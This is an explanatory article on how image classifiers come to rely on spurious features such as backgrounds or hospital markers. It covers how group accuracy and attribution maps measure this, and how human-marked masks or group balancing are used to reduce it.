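# Human-guided alignment of vision models to reduce reliance on spurious features

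## What spurious features are and how reliance on them is measured

Human-guided alignment of a vision model means training an image classifier to rely on features that people have marked as relevant. An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "landbird" or "pneumonia". Its makers train it on labelled images, then measure its accuracy on images they held back. High accuracy does not show which features the classifier uses. If most of the waterbirds in the photographs sit in front of water, a classifier can score well by recognising water, but it will then mislabel a duck in a wood.

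### Core features, spurious features and standard training

A core feature is part of what the label means, such as the bird itself in a bird classifier. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not reliably where the model is used. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) formalizes the distinction by treating an image as a function of core (there called "invariant") and spurious features, and the label as a function of the core features alone. The two sets of features can still be correlated in a dataset because of how the images were collected. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. The shifts that matter here break the link between a spurious feature and the label.

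Standard training takes no account of the distinction. It is also known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define it as the search for the network parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

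Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the output departs from the label. The formula does not depend on why a feature predicts the label. If the bird and the water both predict it in the training images, a network can reach a low loss using either one or a mixture of both. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes such labelled data as data that "under-specifies the task". The argument for feature annotation is that a person's marks supply the missing information.

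When several features fit the training images equally well, which one the network uses depends on other things, such as how easy each is to pick up. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 500 artificial images. Images of one class contained one cross and images of the other contained two, in any position. Every image also had a box in a bottom corner, on the left for one class and on the right for the other. The researchers switched the corners in the validation images, and the network soon scored an AUC of 0 on them. (AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means that every such pair is in the wrong order.) The network had relied on the position of the box,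 although counting crosses would have fitted the training images just as well.

A spurious feature can do harm even when it is rare in the training data. Yang and colleagues added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class, in datasets of 50,000 images or more. They then measured how often adding the same pattern to a test image raised the predicted probability of that class by more than a set threshold. With their strongest noise pattern, altering one to three training images was enough to clearly increase this rate.

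### Two cases from chest X-rays

The best-known medical example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from these two institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the two-hospital data.

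A second network, trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray, was correct on more than 99.9% of the images from both training sites. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. The scanner was another clue. Within Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable machines from different manufacturers, and a network told the two departments apart without error.

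A drop from 0.931 to 0.815 could have other causes, since the Indiana patients also differed. A controlled comparison by Zech and colleagues is better evidence. They drew training sets of equal size and equal overall pneumonia rate, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, AUC was 0.739 on new data from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on new data from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset held only 39 pneumonia cases, but the stronger link between hospital and disease clearly inflated the AUC at the training hospitals.

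The second, more extreme case comes from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups published networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. Their positive images came from one source and their negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a model using 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and more than 112,000 negative ones from the NIH. The model lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

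DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image to find out what the model was using. This changed the model's output far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. They also warned that testing at a second hospital can fail to reveal reliance on shortcuts. Some shortcuts, such as the patient's position in the frame, held in both of their datasets, so part of the accuracy the model kept at the second hospital may also have been spurious. The practical harm was probably small, because DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent".

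### Waterbirds, groups and worst-group accuracy

Nobody has a full list of the spurious features in hospital data, so researchers test their methods on datasets with a known spurious feature. The most widely used is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto landscapes from another. Each image is labeled "waterbird" (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or "landbird". The spurious feature is the background, which is either water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background.

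A group is the set of images that have the same label and either all contain the spurious feature or all lack it. Waterbirds has four groups because it has two labels and two backgrounds. A group label identifies which group an image belongs to, but not where the feature is in the image. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

*On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) lists the group sizes, which allow a worked example. Suppose a classifier recognises the background perfectly but ignores the bird, so it predicts "waterbird" whenever there is water.

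| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of the background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

On images with the same mix of groups as the training set, this classifier gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 out of 4,795 right, an average accuracy of 95.0%. Its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The smallest group makes up 1.2% of the training set, so getting all of it wrong barely lowers average accuracy. On the test set, where each class is split evenly between the backgrounds, the same classifier gets 2,897 of 5,794 right, or 50%. Average accuracy thus depends on the mix of groups, which varies between papers. Sagawa and colleagues weight the groups by their share of the training set, whereas Petryk and colleagues weight all four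 equally.

Real networks fall between this extreme and the ideal. With standard training and default settings, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The same network classified the training images almost perfectly, including the waterbirds on land. A correct answer on a training image that breaks the pattern is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the bird, since it may have memorised that image.

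Worst-group accuracy also varies widely with the training settings. In the same experiments, it fell to 21.3% under a strong penalty on large weights and to 6.7% when training stopped after a single pass through the data, while average accuracy never went below 93.8%. Petryk and colleagues, using different settings, measured 73.1% for standard training on the same dataset. A ten-point gain over the baseline is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which baseline was used, and comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers.

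Measuring worst-group accuracy requires someone to identify the spurious feature beforehand and label the test images for it. A group's average accuracy can also hide differences within the group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the minority group changed. It also includes results on a version of the dataset with corrected labels.

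### Waterbirds-100, Decoy-MNIST and the ISIC skin images

The original Waterbirds training set contains 240 images whose background doesn't match the bird type. Petryk and colleagues generated a harder version, Waterbirds-100. In its training set, all 3,694 landbirds are on land and all 1,101 waterbirds are on water, while the test set keeps all four groups. Worst-group accuracy under standard training fell from 73.1% to 34.3% and varied widely between runs.

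They then used this dataset to show how little the training labels determine which task a network learns. They left the training set unchanged but relabeled the validation and test images by background instead of bird. The training labels fit both tasks perfectly, but a standard network reached 72.9% worst-group accuracy on backgrounds, the unintended task, about twice the figure for birds.

Decoy-MNIST adds an artificial spurious feature to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the version that Heo and colleagues use, one half of each image contains the digit and the other contains a simple colour-based decoy that reveals the label, with the sides assigned at random. At test time, the decoy instead corresponds to a randomly chosen wrong digit. A model trained in the standard way classified 15.1% of test images correctly, compared with about 10% for random guessing. The groups here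 are the ten digits. Other papers, beginning with Ross and colleagues in 2017, have used the name for different constructions, and Heo and colleagues think this is probably why some of their results disagree with earlier ones.

The fourth test bed, ISIC, is a collection of real photographs of skin lesions that a model must classify as cancerous or non-cancerous. It is named after the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. About half of the non-cancerous images show a brightly coloured patch beside the lesion, so a patch predicts that a lesion is non-cancerous even though the patch is unrelated to the skin. Heo and colleagues report that a model with standard training correctly classified 96.5% of the non-cancerous images with a patch, 79.6% of the cancerous images, and only 55.9% of the non-cancerous images without a patch. The gap between the two non-cancerous groups probably overstates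 the patch's influence slightly, because the images with patches are consistently at a lower scale and Heo and colleagues suspect that they are easier to classify anyway.

### Attribution maps

Accuracy by group shows on which images a model fails. An attribution map, also called a saliency map, addresses a different matter: it estimates how much each pixel or region of one image contributed to the model's output. The simplest kind is the input gradient. For an image *x* and the model's score ŷ for some class, the value at pixel *p* is

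$$G_p = \left|\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

The gradient of the score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel alone becomes slightly brighter or darker. To compute it, one runs the image through the network to get the score, then works backwards through the layers with the chain rule. Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the network's weights, but here it continues down to the pixels. The absolute values of the gradients, arranged in the shape of the image, form the saliency map.

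Suppose a model had two inputs, the brightness *a* of a pixel on the bird and the brightness *b* of a pixel on the water, and computed the score 0.2*a* + 3*b*. The input gradient would be 0.2 at the bird and 3 at the water, so the gradient map would show strong reliance on the background. The gradient of this toy model is the same for every image, but in a deep network it varies from image to image and describes the response to small changes around one image. It does not directly measure what would happen if the whole background changed.

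Two other methods are common in the literature. Grad-CAM combines the outputs of a late layer of the network, weighted by their gradients, into a coarse map of regions. Petryk and colleagues used a map of 7 × 7 cells, which they enlarged to cover an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score backwards, layer by layer, among the units that produced it, until every pixel has a share.

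Researchers can turn such a map into a number by comparing it with a mask that marks which pixels of the image are relevant or irrelevant. Viviano and colleagues select the pixels with the highest attribution, as many as the mask contains, and divide the overlap between these pixels and the mask by the total area the two cover. Petryk and colleagues use a cruder test called the Pointing Game, which a model passes on an image if the peak of the map falls inside the outline of the bird. They made their maps with RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the model's output. Networks with standard training passed on 60.0% of the Waterbirds images and 46.5% of the Waterbirds-100 images. Worst-group accuracy also fell from Waterbirds to Waterbirds-100, but by much more.

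## The case for having people mark the relevant features

An attribution map can show that a network relies on the background, but it does not change the network. When a core feature and a spurious feature appear together in every training image, the labels alone cannot correct this reliance, because they fit both features equally well. A person who knows what the label means can supply the missing information by marking the core feature, such as the bird in a photo labeled by species.

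### What the labels leave open

Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, retells a parable about a father and son on a motorway bridge. The father calls out whenever a sports car passes underneath. After ten minutes the boy says he understands and points to an old red Volkswagen Beetle, because he has concluded that all sports cars are red. His rule fit what his father had told him. Ross observes that people usually teach with explanations as well as examples, whereas a classifier receives only inputs and answers. Developers can narrow the choice of rules in other ways, such as preferring small weights, building assumptions into the structure of the network, or collecting far more data, though more data will help only if it includes cars that break the pattern.

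Researchers call this situation underspecification, the term that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used in the title of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A model with two inputs shows it in numbers. Let $x_1$ be the core feature (1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and $x_2$ the spurious one (1 for water, −1 for land). The model predicts "waterbird" with probability

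$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)}}$$

In the training data $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, so the prediction depends only on the sum of the two weights. Models with weights (1, 3) and (4, 0) therefore have the same training loss, and both give a waterbird on water a 0.98 probability of being a waterbird. For a waterbird on land, where the inputs are (1, −1), the first model gives 0.12 and the second gives 0.98.

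The usual preference for small weights makes this problem worse. The sum of squared weights is 10 for (1, 3) and 16 for (4, 0), so penalizing that sum favours the model that misclassifies the waterbird on land. Among all pairs that add up to 4, the penalty would favour (2, 2), which gives that bird a probability of exactly 0.5.

Now suppose that a person marks $x_2$ as irrelevant. The best-known attribution penalty, from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, adds up the logarithms of the class probabilities, takes the rate at which this total changes with the irrelevant input, and squares it. With two classes the total is log *p* + log(1 − *p*), and the penalty works out as

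$$\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_2}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big]\right)^2 = w_2^2\,(1-2p)^2$$

At the training point (1, 1), this is about 8.4 for the weights (1, 3), 3.7 for (2, 2) and 0 for (4, 0). Adding the penalty to the training loss therefore breaks the tie in favour of the model that uses the bird. The penalty discourages a large $w_2$ and affects $w_1$ only indirectly: the ordinary loss increases $w_1$ because the model still has to fit the labels.

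A drawback of the factor $(1-2p)^2$ is that it is zero when *p* is 0.5, so an image on which this two-class model is undecided adds nothing to the penalty, however large $w_2$ is.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

For a network with many pixels and classes, the full loss of Ross and colleagues has three terms:

$$L = \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \lambda_1 \underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left((1-M_{nd})\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \lambda_2 \underbrace{\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}$$

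Here *n* runs over the images, *k* over the classes and *d* over the pixel values. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability. The mask $M_{nd}$ is 1 where a person has marked the pixel as relevant and 0 where it is irrelevant. (Ross and colleagues write the mask the other way round.)

The "right answers" term is the cross-entropy loss, which standard training minimises without the other two terms. The "right reasons" term is the attribution penalty. Its factor $1-M_{nd}$ removes the relevant pixels, so the penalty grows only with the gradients at the irrelevant ones. The last term is the usual penalty on large weights, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

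In each training step, the program computes the input gradients, multiplies them by $1-M$, squares them and adds them up. Another backward pass finds how each weight of the network affects the result. This pass takes the gradient of a gradient, so the method is slower and uses more memory than standard training.

Ross and colleagues penalise gradients at the irrelevant pixels rather than demanding large gradients at the relevant ones, for two reasons. A model that is sure of its answer should often have small gradients even at the relevant pixels, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. The researchers also preferred a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, since people's marks may be imprecise. An image without a mask adds nothing to the "right reasons" term, so annotators don't have to mark every training image.

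$\lambda_1$ is hard to choose because developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on validation images, and if those images contain the same spurious feature, the most accurate model may be one that relies on it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equal in size. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger value the labels had too little influence and the model did no better than guessing.

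The researchers' clearest demonstration used artificial images of 5 × 5 pixels that could be classified by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. The other class had neither property. A small network with standard training learned the corner rule every time. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule. They had to mark about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some marked images. With intermediate settings, the network used a mix of both rules.

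Experiments on the same images show that marking features can reduce or increase the amount of training data a network needs. When everything except the corners was marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without masks. Marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. The network still had to learn the top-row rule, which Ross and colleagues suggest is inherently harder because three pixels can differ in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only 4.

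In their version of Decoy-MNIST, each image had a grey square in a random corner. The square's shade corresponded to the digit in training but was random at test time. Standard training gave 55% accuracy on the test images, while the same network scored 96% on ordinary digits. Marking the squares as irrelevant brought accuracy back to 96%. This is a favourable case, because the spurious feature is small, separate from the digit, and in an exactly known position.

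Ross and colleagues also tested a method that starts without masks. They trained a network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest as irrelevant, trained another network with a penalty on large gradients at those pixels, and repeated the process. This produces a series of models that fit the labels for different reasons, and an expert can inspect them and choose one. On Decoy-MNIST, a single repetition recovered the accuracy on ordinary digits, although one of the later models began to use the grey squares again. The expert still supplies the missing knowledge, but by judging a few trained models instead of marking many images.

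Results on real medical scans were weaker. *GradMask* (Simpson, Dutil and colleagues, 2019) penalised gradients outside the outline of the lesion. The penalty applied to the difference between the "diseased" and "healthy" scores, so a pixel that moved both scores equally was not penalised. Training sets had only 64 or 128 images. Averaged over 20 runs, AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 for liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 for pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 for heart scans, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 for brain tumours. Most of these differences are no larger than the spread between runs. None of the four datasets had a known spurious feature that changed at test time, so the penalty may have had little to correct.

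### What different penalties demand inside and outside the mask

Ross and colleagues' method is one of several that add a term to the training loss to compare the model's attribution map with a target. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gives the general form of this loss. For images, the target is usually a box or an outline, but Talies and colleagues derived theirs from the physical stress around the tip of a crack.

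Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) compared four such terms in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*. Let $S_p$ be the attribution at pixel *p* and $S_p^+$ its positive part (negative values become 0). A hat means the map has been rescaled so that its largest value is 1, and *N* is the number of pixels.

$$L_1:\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_p \left|M_p - \hat{S}_p^+\right|$$

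$$\text{Per-pixel cross-entropy:}\quad -\frac{1}{\sum_p M_p}\sum_p M_p \log \hat{S}_p^+$$

$$\text{RRR*}:\quad \sum_p (1-M_p)\,\hat{S}_p^2$$

$$\text{Energy:}\quad -\frac{\sum_p M_p S_p^+}{\sum_p S_p^+}$$

The L1 loss is lowest when attribution is uniformly high inside the mask and zero outside. Per-pixel cross-entropy is also lowest when attribution is high everywhere inside the mask, but attribution outside does not affect it. RRR*, which extends a loss term from Ross and colleagues to any attribution map, penalizes only attribution outside the mask. The Energy loss, which Rao and colleagues introduced, falls as the share of positive attribution inside the mask rises, regardless of how that attribution is spread within the mask.

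The differences matter because annotators often draw boxes, and a box around a bird also contains some background. Suppose an image has four pixels: a bird pixel and a grass pixel inside the box, and two more background pixels outside it. The table gives each loss (lower is better) for three possible maps, with the pixels in that order.

| Attribution map | L1 | Per-pixel cross-entropy | RRR* | Energy |
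|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the bird: (1, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.225 | 1.15 | 0 | −1 |
| The whole box: (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The whole image: (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |

L1 and per-pixel cross-entropy both penalise a map that highlights only the bird, because it leaves out the grass inside the box. Per-pixel cross-entropy also gives a perfect score to a map that covers the whole image, so it cannot discourage reliance on the background. RRR* and Energy accept any map that stays inside the box, which is an advantage when the annotations are boxes instead of exact outlines.

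All four losses score pixels one at a time, and some spurious features cannot be separated from relevant ones that way. If every digit 3 in the training set is red, the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels. Rieger, Singh and colleagues addressed this in *Interpretations are Useful* (2019) with contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). Contextual decomposition splits the network's output, layer by layer, into a part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a part from everything else. The penalty is the distance between the group's part and a target, which the user sets to zero if the group is irrelevant. Computing the split takes only a forward pass, so training does not have to differentiate a gradient.

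Rieger and colleagues tested their method, CDEP, on coloured digits whose colours changed at test time. They penalised the contributions of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues left it at 0.2%. CDEP changed what the network used, but the network was still a poor digit classifier. The gradient penalty did better on Decoy-MNIST, where position separates the spurious features from the relevant ones, reaching 99.0% accuracy compared with 97.2% for CDEP.

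Rieger and colleagues also tested CDEP on the ISIC skin photographs, using a colour rule to generate masks for the coloured patches automatically. On test images without patches, AUC was 0.87 with standard training, 0.89 with CDEP, and 0.75 with the gradient penalty. Simply leaving the images with patches out of the training set gave 0.88. The gradient penalty's score is less reliable because memory limits forced them to train it in small batches and prevented a wider search for good settings.

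### Guidance on ordinary photographs

Most of this early evidence came from small or artificial datasets. Rao and colleagues ran a much broader comparison on PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, two collections of everyday photographs that often show several labelled objects. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, fine-tuned them on the new labels, and then continued training with an attribution penalty. For masks they used bounding boxes, which are much quicker to draw than outlines. For each image in a batch, they picked one of the labelled classes at random and penalised only the map for that class, which kept the amount of computation manageable.

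They varied the attribution method together with the network:

- An ordinary ResNet-50, a standard image network, with maps that multiply each pixel by its gradient.
- A variant called X-DNN, with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one.
- A B-cos network, whose design makes the contribution of each pixel to the output directly available.

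They also tried Grad-CAM, and applied the penalties at the input pixels, at the last layer and at layers between. To measure localisation, they compared the maps with the boxes using the EPG score (for "energy-based pointing game"), which is the share of positive attribution inside the box, and intersection over union (IoU), the kind of overlap ratio that Viviano and colleagues used. They measured classification by F1, which combines the share of predicted objects that are really there with the share of real objects that the model finds.

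No single setting was best on every measure, so Rao and colleagues compared trade-off curves. The Energy loss gave the best combinations of EPG and F1 for all three kinds of network on both datasets, while the L1 loss usually gave the best combinations of IoU and F1. The Energy loss's advantage on EPG is partly built in, because the loss is the negative of the EPG score. A more independent test used the exact object outlines available for some VOC test images. Within the bounding boxes, the Energy loss put a larger share of the attribution on the object itself than the L1 loss did, for every network and layer tested.

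Of the three networks, B-cos responded best to guidance at the input pixels. One version reached an EPG score of 71.7 with an F1 of 79.4%. The highest EPG scores were 55.8 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 62.3 for X-DNN, both with F1 near 69%. Guidance at the last layer worked well for all three. Guiding the B-cos network at a middle layer improved its pixel-level maps about as much as guiding it at the input, and training ran 1.7 times as fast.

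Pushing attribution further into the boxes generally lowered F1 somewhat, although some models improved at both localisation and classification. One X-DNN gained 7.2 points in EPG and 1.4 points in F1. Rao and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for the trade-off. The test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, so a person standing nearby is still useful evidence for a bicycle, and a model that has to ignore the person loses that evidence. Human guidance should therefore help mainly under a distribution shift, and may appear to hurt performance on data without one.

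Guidance needed few boxes. With boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs), the EPG score of a B-cos network rose by up to 23.0 points and F1 fell by only 0.3. IoU rose by at most 1.4 points, with a 2.5-point drop in F1. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them.

The boxes could also be imprecise. Rao and colleagues enlarged them by 10%, 25% and 50% during training and measured localisation against the original boxes. Localisation hardly changed under the Energy loss but became markedly worse under L1. As the four-pixel example shows, L1 trains the network to fill the box, so enlarging the box adds background to fill.

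### The same labels with opposite marks

Waterbirds-100, where bird and background always match in training, provides the distribution shift that VOC and COCO lack. Rao and colleagues trained on it with boxes around the birds in a random 1% of the images, about 48 in all. They chose their final models using validation images in which bird and background also always matched. This is stricter than using a balanced validation set, which would have leaked information about the test.

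With the B-cos network and the Energy loss at the input, accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 43.4% to 56.1%, compared with 51.1% for L1. Rao and colleagues report these figures as worst-group accuracy, but their results by group show that this network did worse on landbirds on water, where accuracy rose only from 37.2% to 40.4%. Worst-group accuracy usually means accuracy on the group where the model does worst, so by that definition the gain was about 3 points rather than 13.

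The choice of network and layer made a large difference. The table gives accuracy under the Energy loss for the two groups that never appear in training.

| Network | Test group | No guidance | Guided at the input | Guided at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | Waterbirds on land | 43.4% | 56.1% | 53.1% |
| B-cos | Landbirds on water | 37.2% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| X-DNN | Waterbirds on land | 38.6% | 49.2% | 54.2% |
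| X-DNN | Landbirds on water | 39.8% | 47.0% | 42.5% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Waterbirds on land | 53.7% | 47.9% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Landbirds on water | 39.6% | 42.4% | 56.1% |

Guidance raised the lower of the two group accuracies for every network, by 3 to 17 points. The ordinary ResNet-50 guided at its last layer gained the most, although it had the least detailed maps in the VOC experiments. Each guided accuracy is an average of only four runs, and some vary a good deal. The 56.1% for landbirds on water, for example, has a standard deviation of 7 points. Even the best guided network misclassified about four in ten birds on the wrong background.

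Rao and colleagues then tested the reversed task from Petryk and colleagues, in which the network has to recognise the background. The mask marked everything outside the box as relevant. For the B-cos network with the Energy loss at the input, accuracy on images of waterbirds on land rose from 56.6% to 62.8%, and overall accuracy rose from 80.1% to 83.6%.

Comparing the two tasks gives the most direct evidence for the argument from underspecification. Without guidance, the B-cos network put 43.4% of waterbirds on land in the class it had learned from waterbirds on water. That share rose to 56.1% when the birds were marked as relevant and fell to 37.2% when the backgrounds were. The labels were identical in all three cases, so the marks on some 48 images caused the difference. The effect was only partial, however, and guidance did not improve the reversed task in every setting. When Rao and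 colleagues guided the ordinary ResNet-50 towards backgrounds at the input, its overall accuracy fell from 78.1% to 75.1%.

### Refinements since 2025

Recent work has adapted these losses to images with several abnormalities. One chest X-ray may show an enlarged heart and a scarred lung, and a single mask for both would let the network use the lung to detect the heart condition. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) therefore made a separate Grad-CAM map for each abnormality and compared it only with the boxes radiologists had drawn for that abnormality. Their loss, which resembles the Energy loss, keeps the part of the map with at least half the maximum strength and penalises the share that falls outside the boxes. They averaged the penalty within each abnormality before averaging across abnormalities, so that common conditions would not dominate. Their earlier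 *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) used a separate classifier for each condition and compared different output scores as the basis for the Grad-CAM map.

Faruqui and Dubey tested four networks on 15,000 X-rays covering 14 abnormalities. The share of attribution inside the correct boxes rose from 0.05–0.14 to 0.40–0.63, with most of the increase coming at the weakest penalty setting. Classification performance changed much less, with F1 pooled over all abnormalities changing by −0.014 to +0.037. They trained each model only once, so the smaller changes may be noise. The test X-rays came from the same collection as the training X-rays, so the experiment could not show whether guidance helps at another hospital.

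Masks have little effect on some networks. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) used outlines of manufacturing defects to guide four convolutional networks, each in two training settings. Localisation on new images improved significantly in four of the eight cases, by 4% to 19% relative to standard training. ConvNeXt-T, one of the four, did not respond to this guidance in either setting.

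Other refinements change where the mask comes from. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) applies a gradient penalty to regions that an image generator is known to have edited, and *From Attribution to Action* (2025) trains a second network to produce the masks.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, changed the penalty of Ross and colleagues itself. A gradient that is small at a training image may be large again once the background has changed a little. Their version, called R4, penalises the largest gradient that occurs anywhere within a set distance ε of the image, when only the irrelevant pixels change:

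$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| < \varepsilon} \left\| (1-M) \odot \nabla_x f\big(x + (1-M)\odot \xi\big) \right\|_2$$

Here ξ is the change to the image, *f* is the network's output, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the factor $1-M$ confines both the change and the penalty to the irrelevant pixels. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it by trying random changes and keeping the worst, by using gradient steps to search for a bad change, or by calculating an upper limit for all changes within the distance. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Decoy-MNIST, the ISIC skin photographs and a dataset of plant images.

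| Training method | Decoy-MNIST | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| R4, random changes | 88.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| R4, gradient search | 89.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| R4, upper limit | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

All three versions beat the original penalty on every dataset, but their ranking varies by dataset and some results are unstable. On the plant images, the standard deviation between runs was 29 points with random changes and 1 point with the upper limit. Rieger and colleagues found that the original penalty did poorly, but on ISIC here it raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points, although average accuracy across the groups fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. The random version of R4 raised both, to 78.2% on the worst group and 87.3% on average.

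## The case for balancing groups of examples instead

Group labels carry less information than masks. The argument for using them is that networks often learn the core feature even without masks, but rely on the spurious one because it lowers the loss on nearly every training image. Developers can remove that advantage by changing how much each image counts toward the loss, without specifying which parts of the image matter.

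Group labels also work for spurious features that a box can't separate from the core feature. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the usual task is to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Gender would be hard to mark as a region of a face, but one tag per photograph is enough to define the groups.

### Subsampling and reweighting

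The simplest method is to discard images until all groups are the same size. The smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images. Keeping 56 random images from each of the four groups leaves 224 of the original 4,795, or 4.7%. Half of the birds in each class are then on water, so the background no longer predicts the label.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared this method, called subsampling, with reweighting, which keeps every image but draws from all groups equally often during training. (Their list of group sizes swaps the two bird classes.) With *m* groups, and $n_g$ images in group *g*, reweighting minimises

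$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{g=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Compared with standard training, balancing the groups multiplies the loss on each image by $n/(m\,n_g)$, where $n$ is the number of training images, $m$ is the number of groups, and $n_g$ is the number of images in that image's group. The factor is 21.4 for a waterbird on land and 0.34 for a landbird on land, so one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

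Both methods have versions that balance classes instead of groups and need no group labels. On Waterbirds, subsampling by class keeps 1,113 images of each class, but about 95% of the waterbirds are still on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so the background predicts the class as well as before.

Reweighting has a weakness that subsampling lacks. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss on each one close to zero, so multiplying an image's loss by 62 still leaves it very small. Idrissi and colleagues cite a proof that when a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, logistic regression without a penalty on large parameters converges to the boundary with the widest margin. The images nearest the boundary determine its position, whatever positive weights they are given. Subsampling can move the boundary because it removes some of those images.

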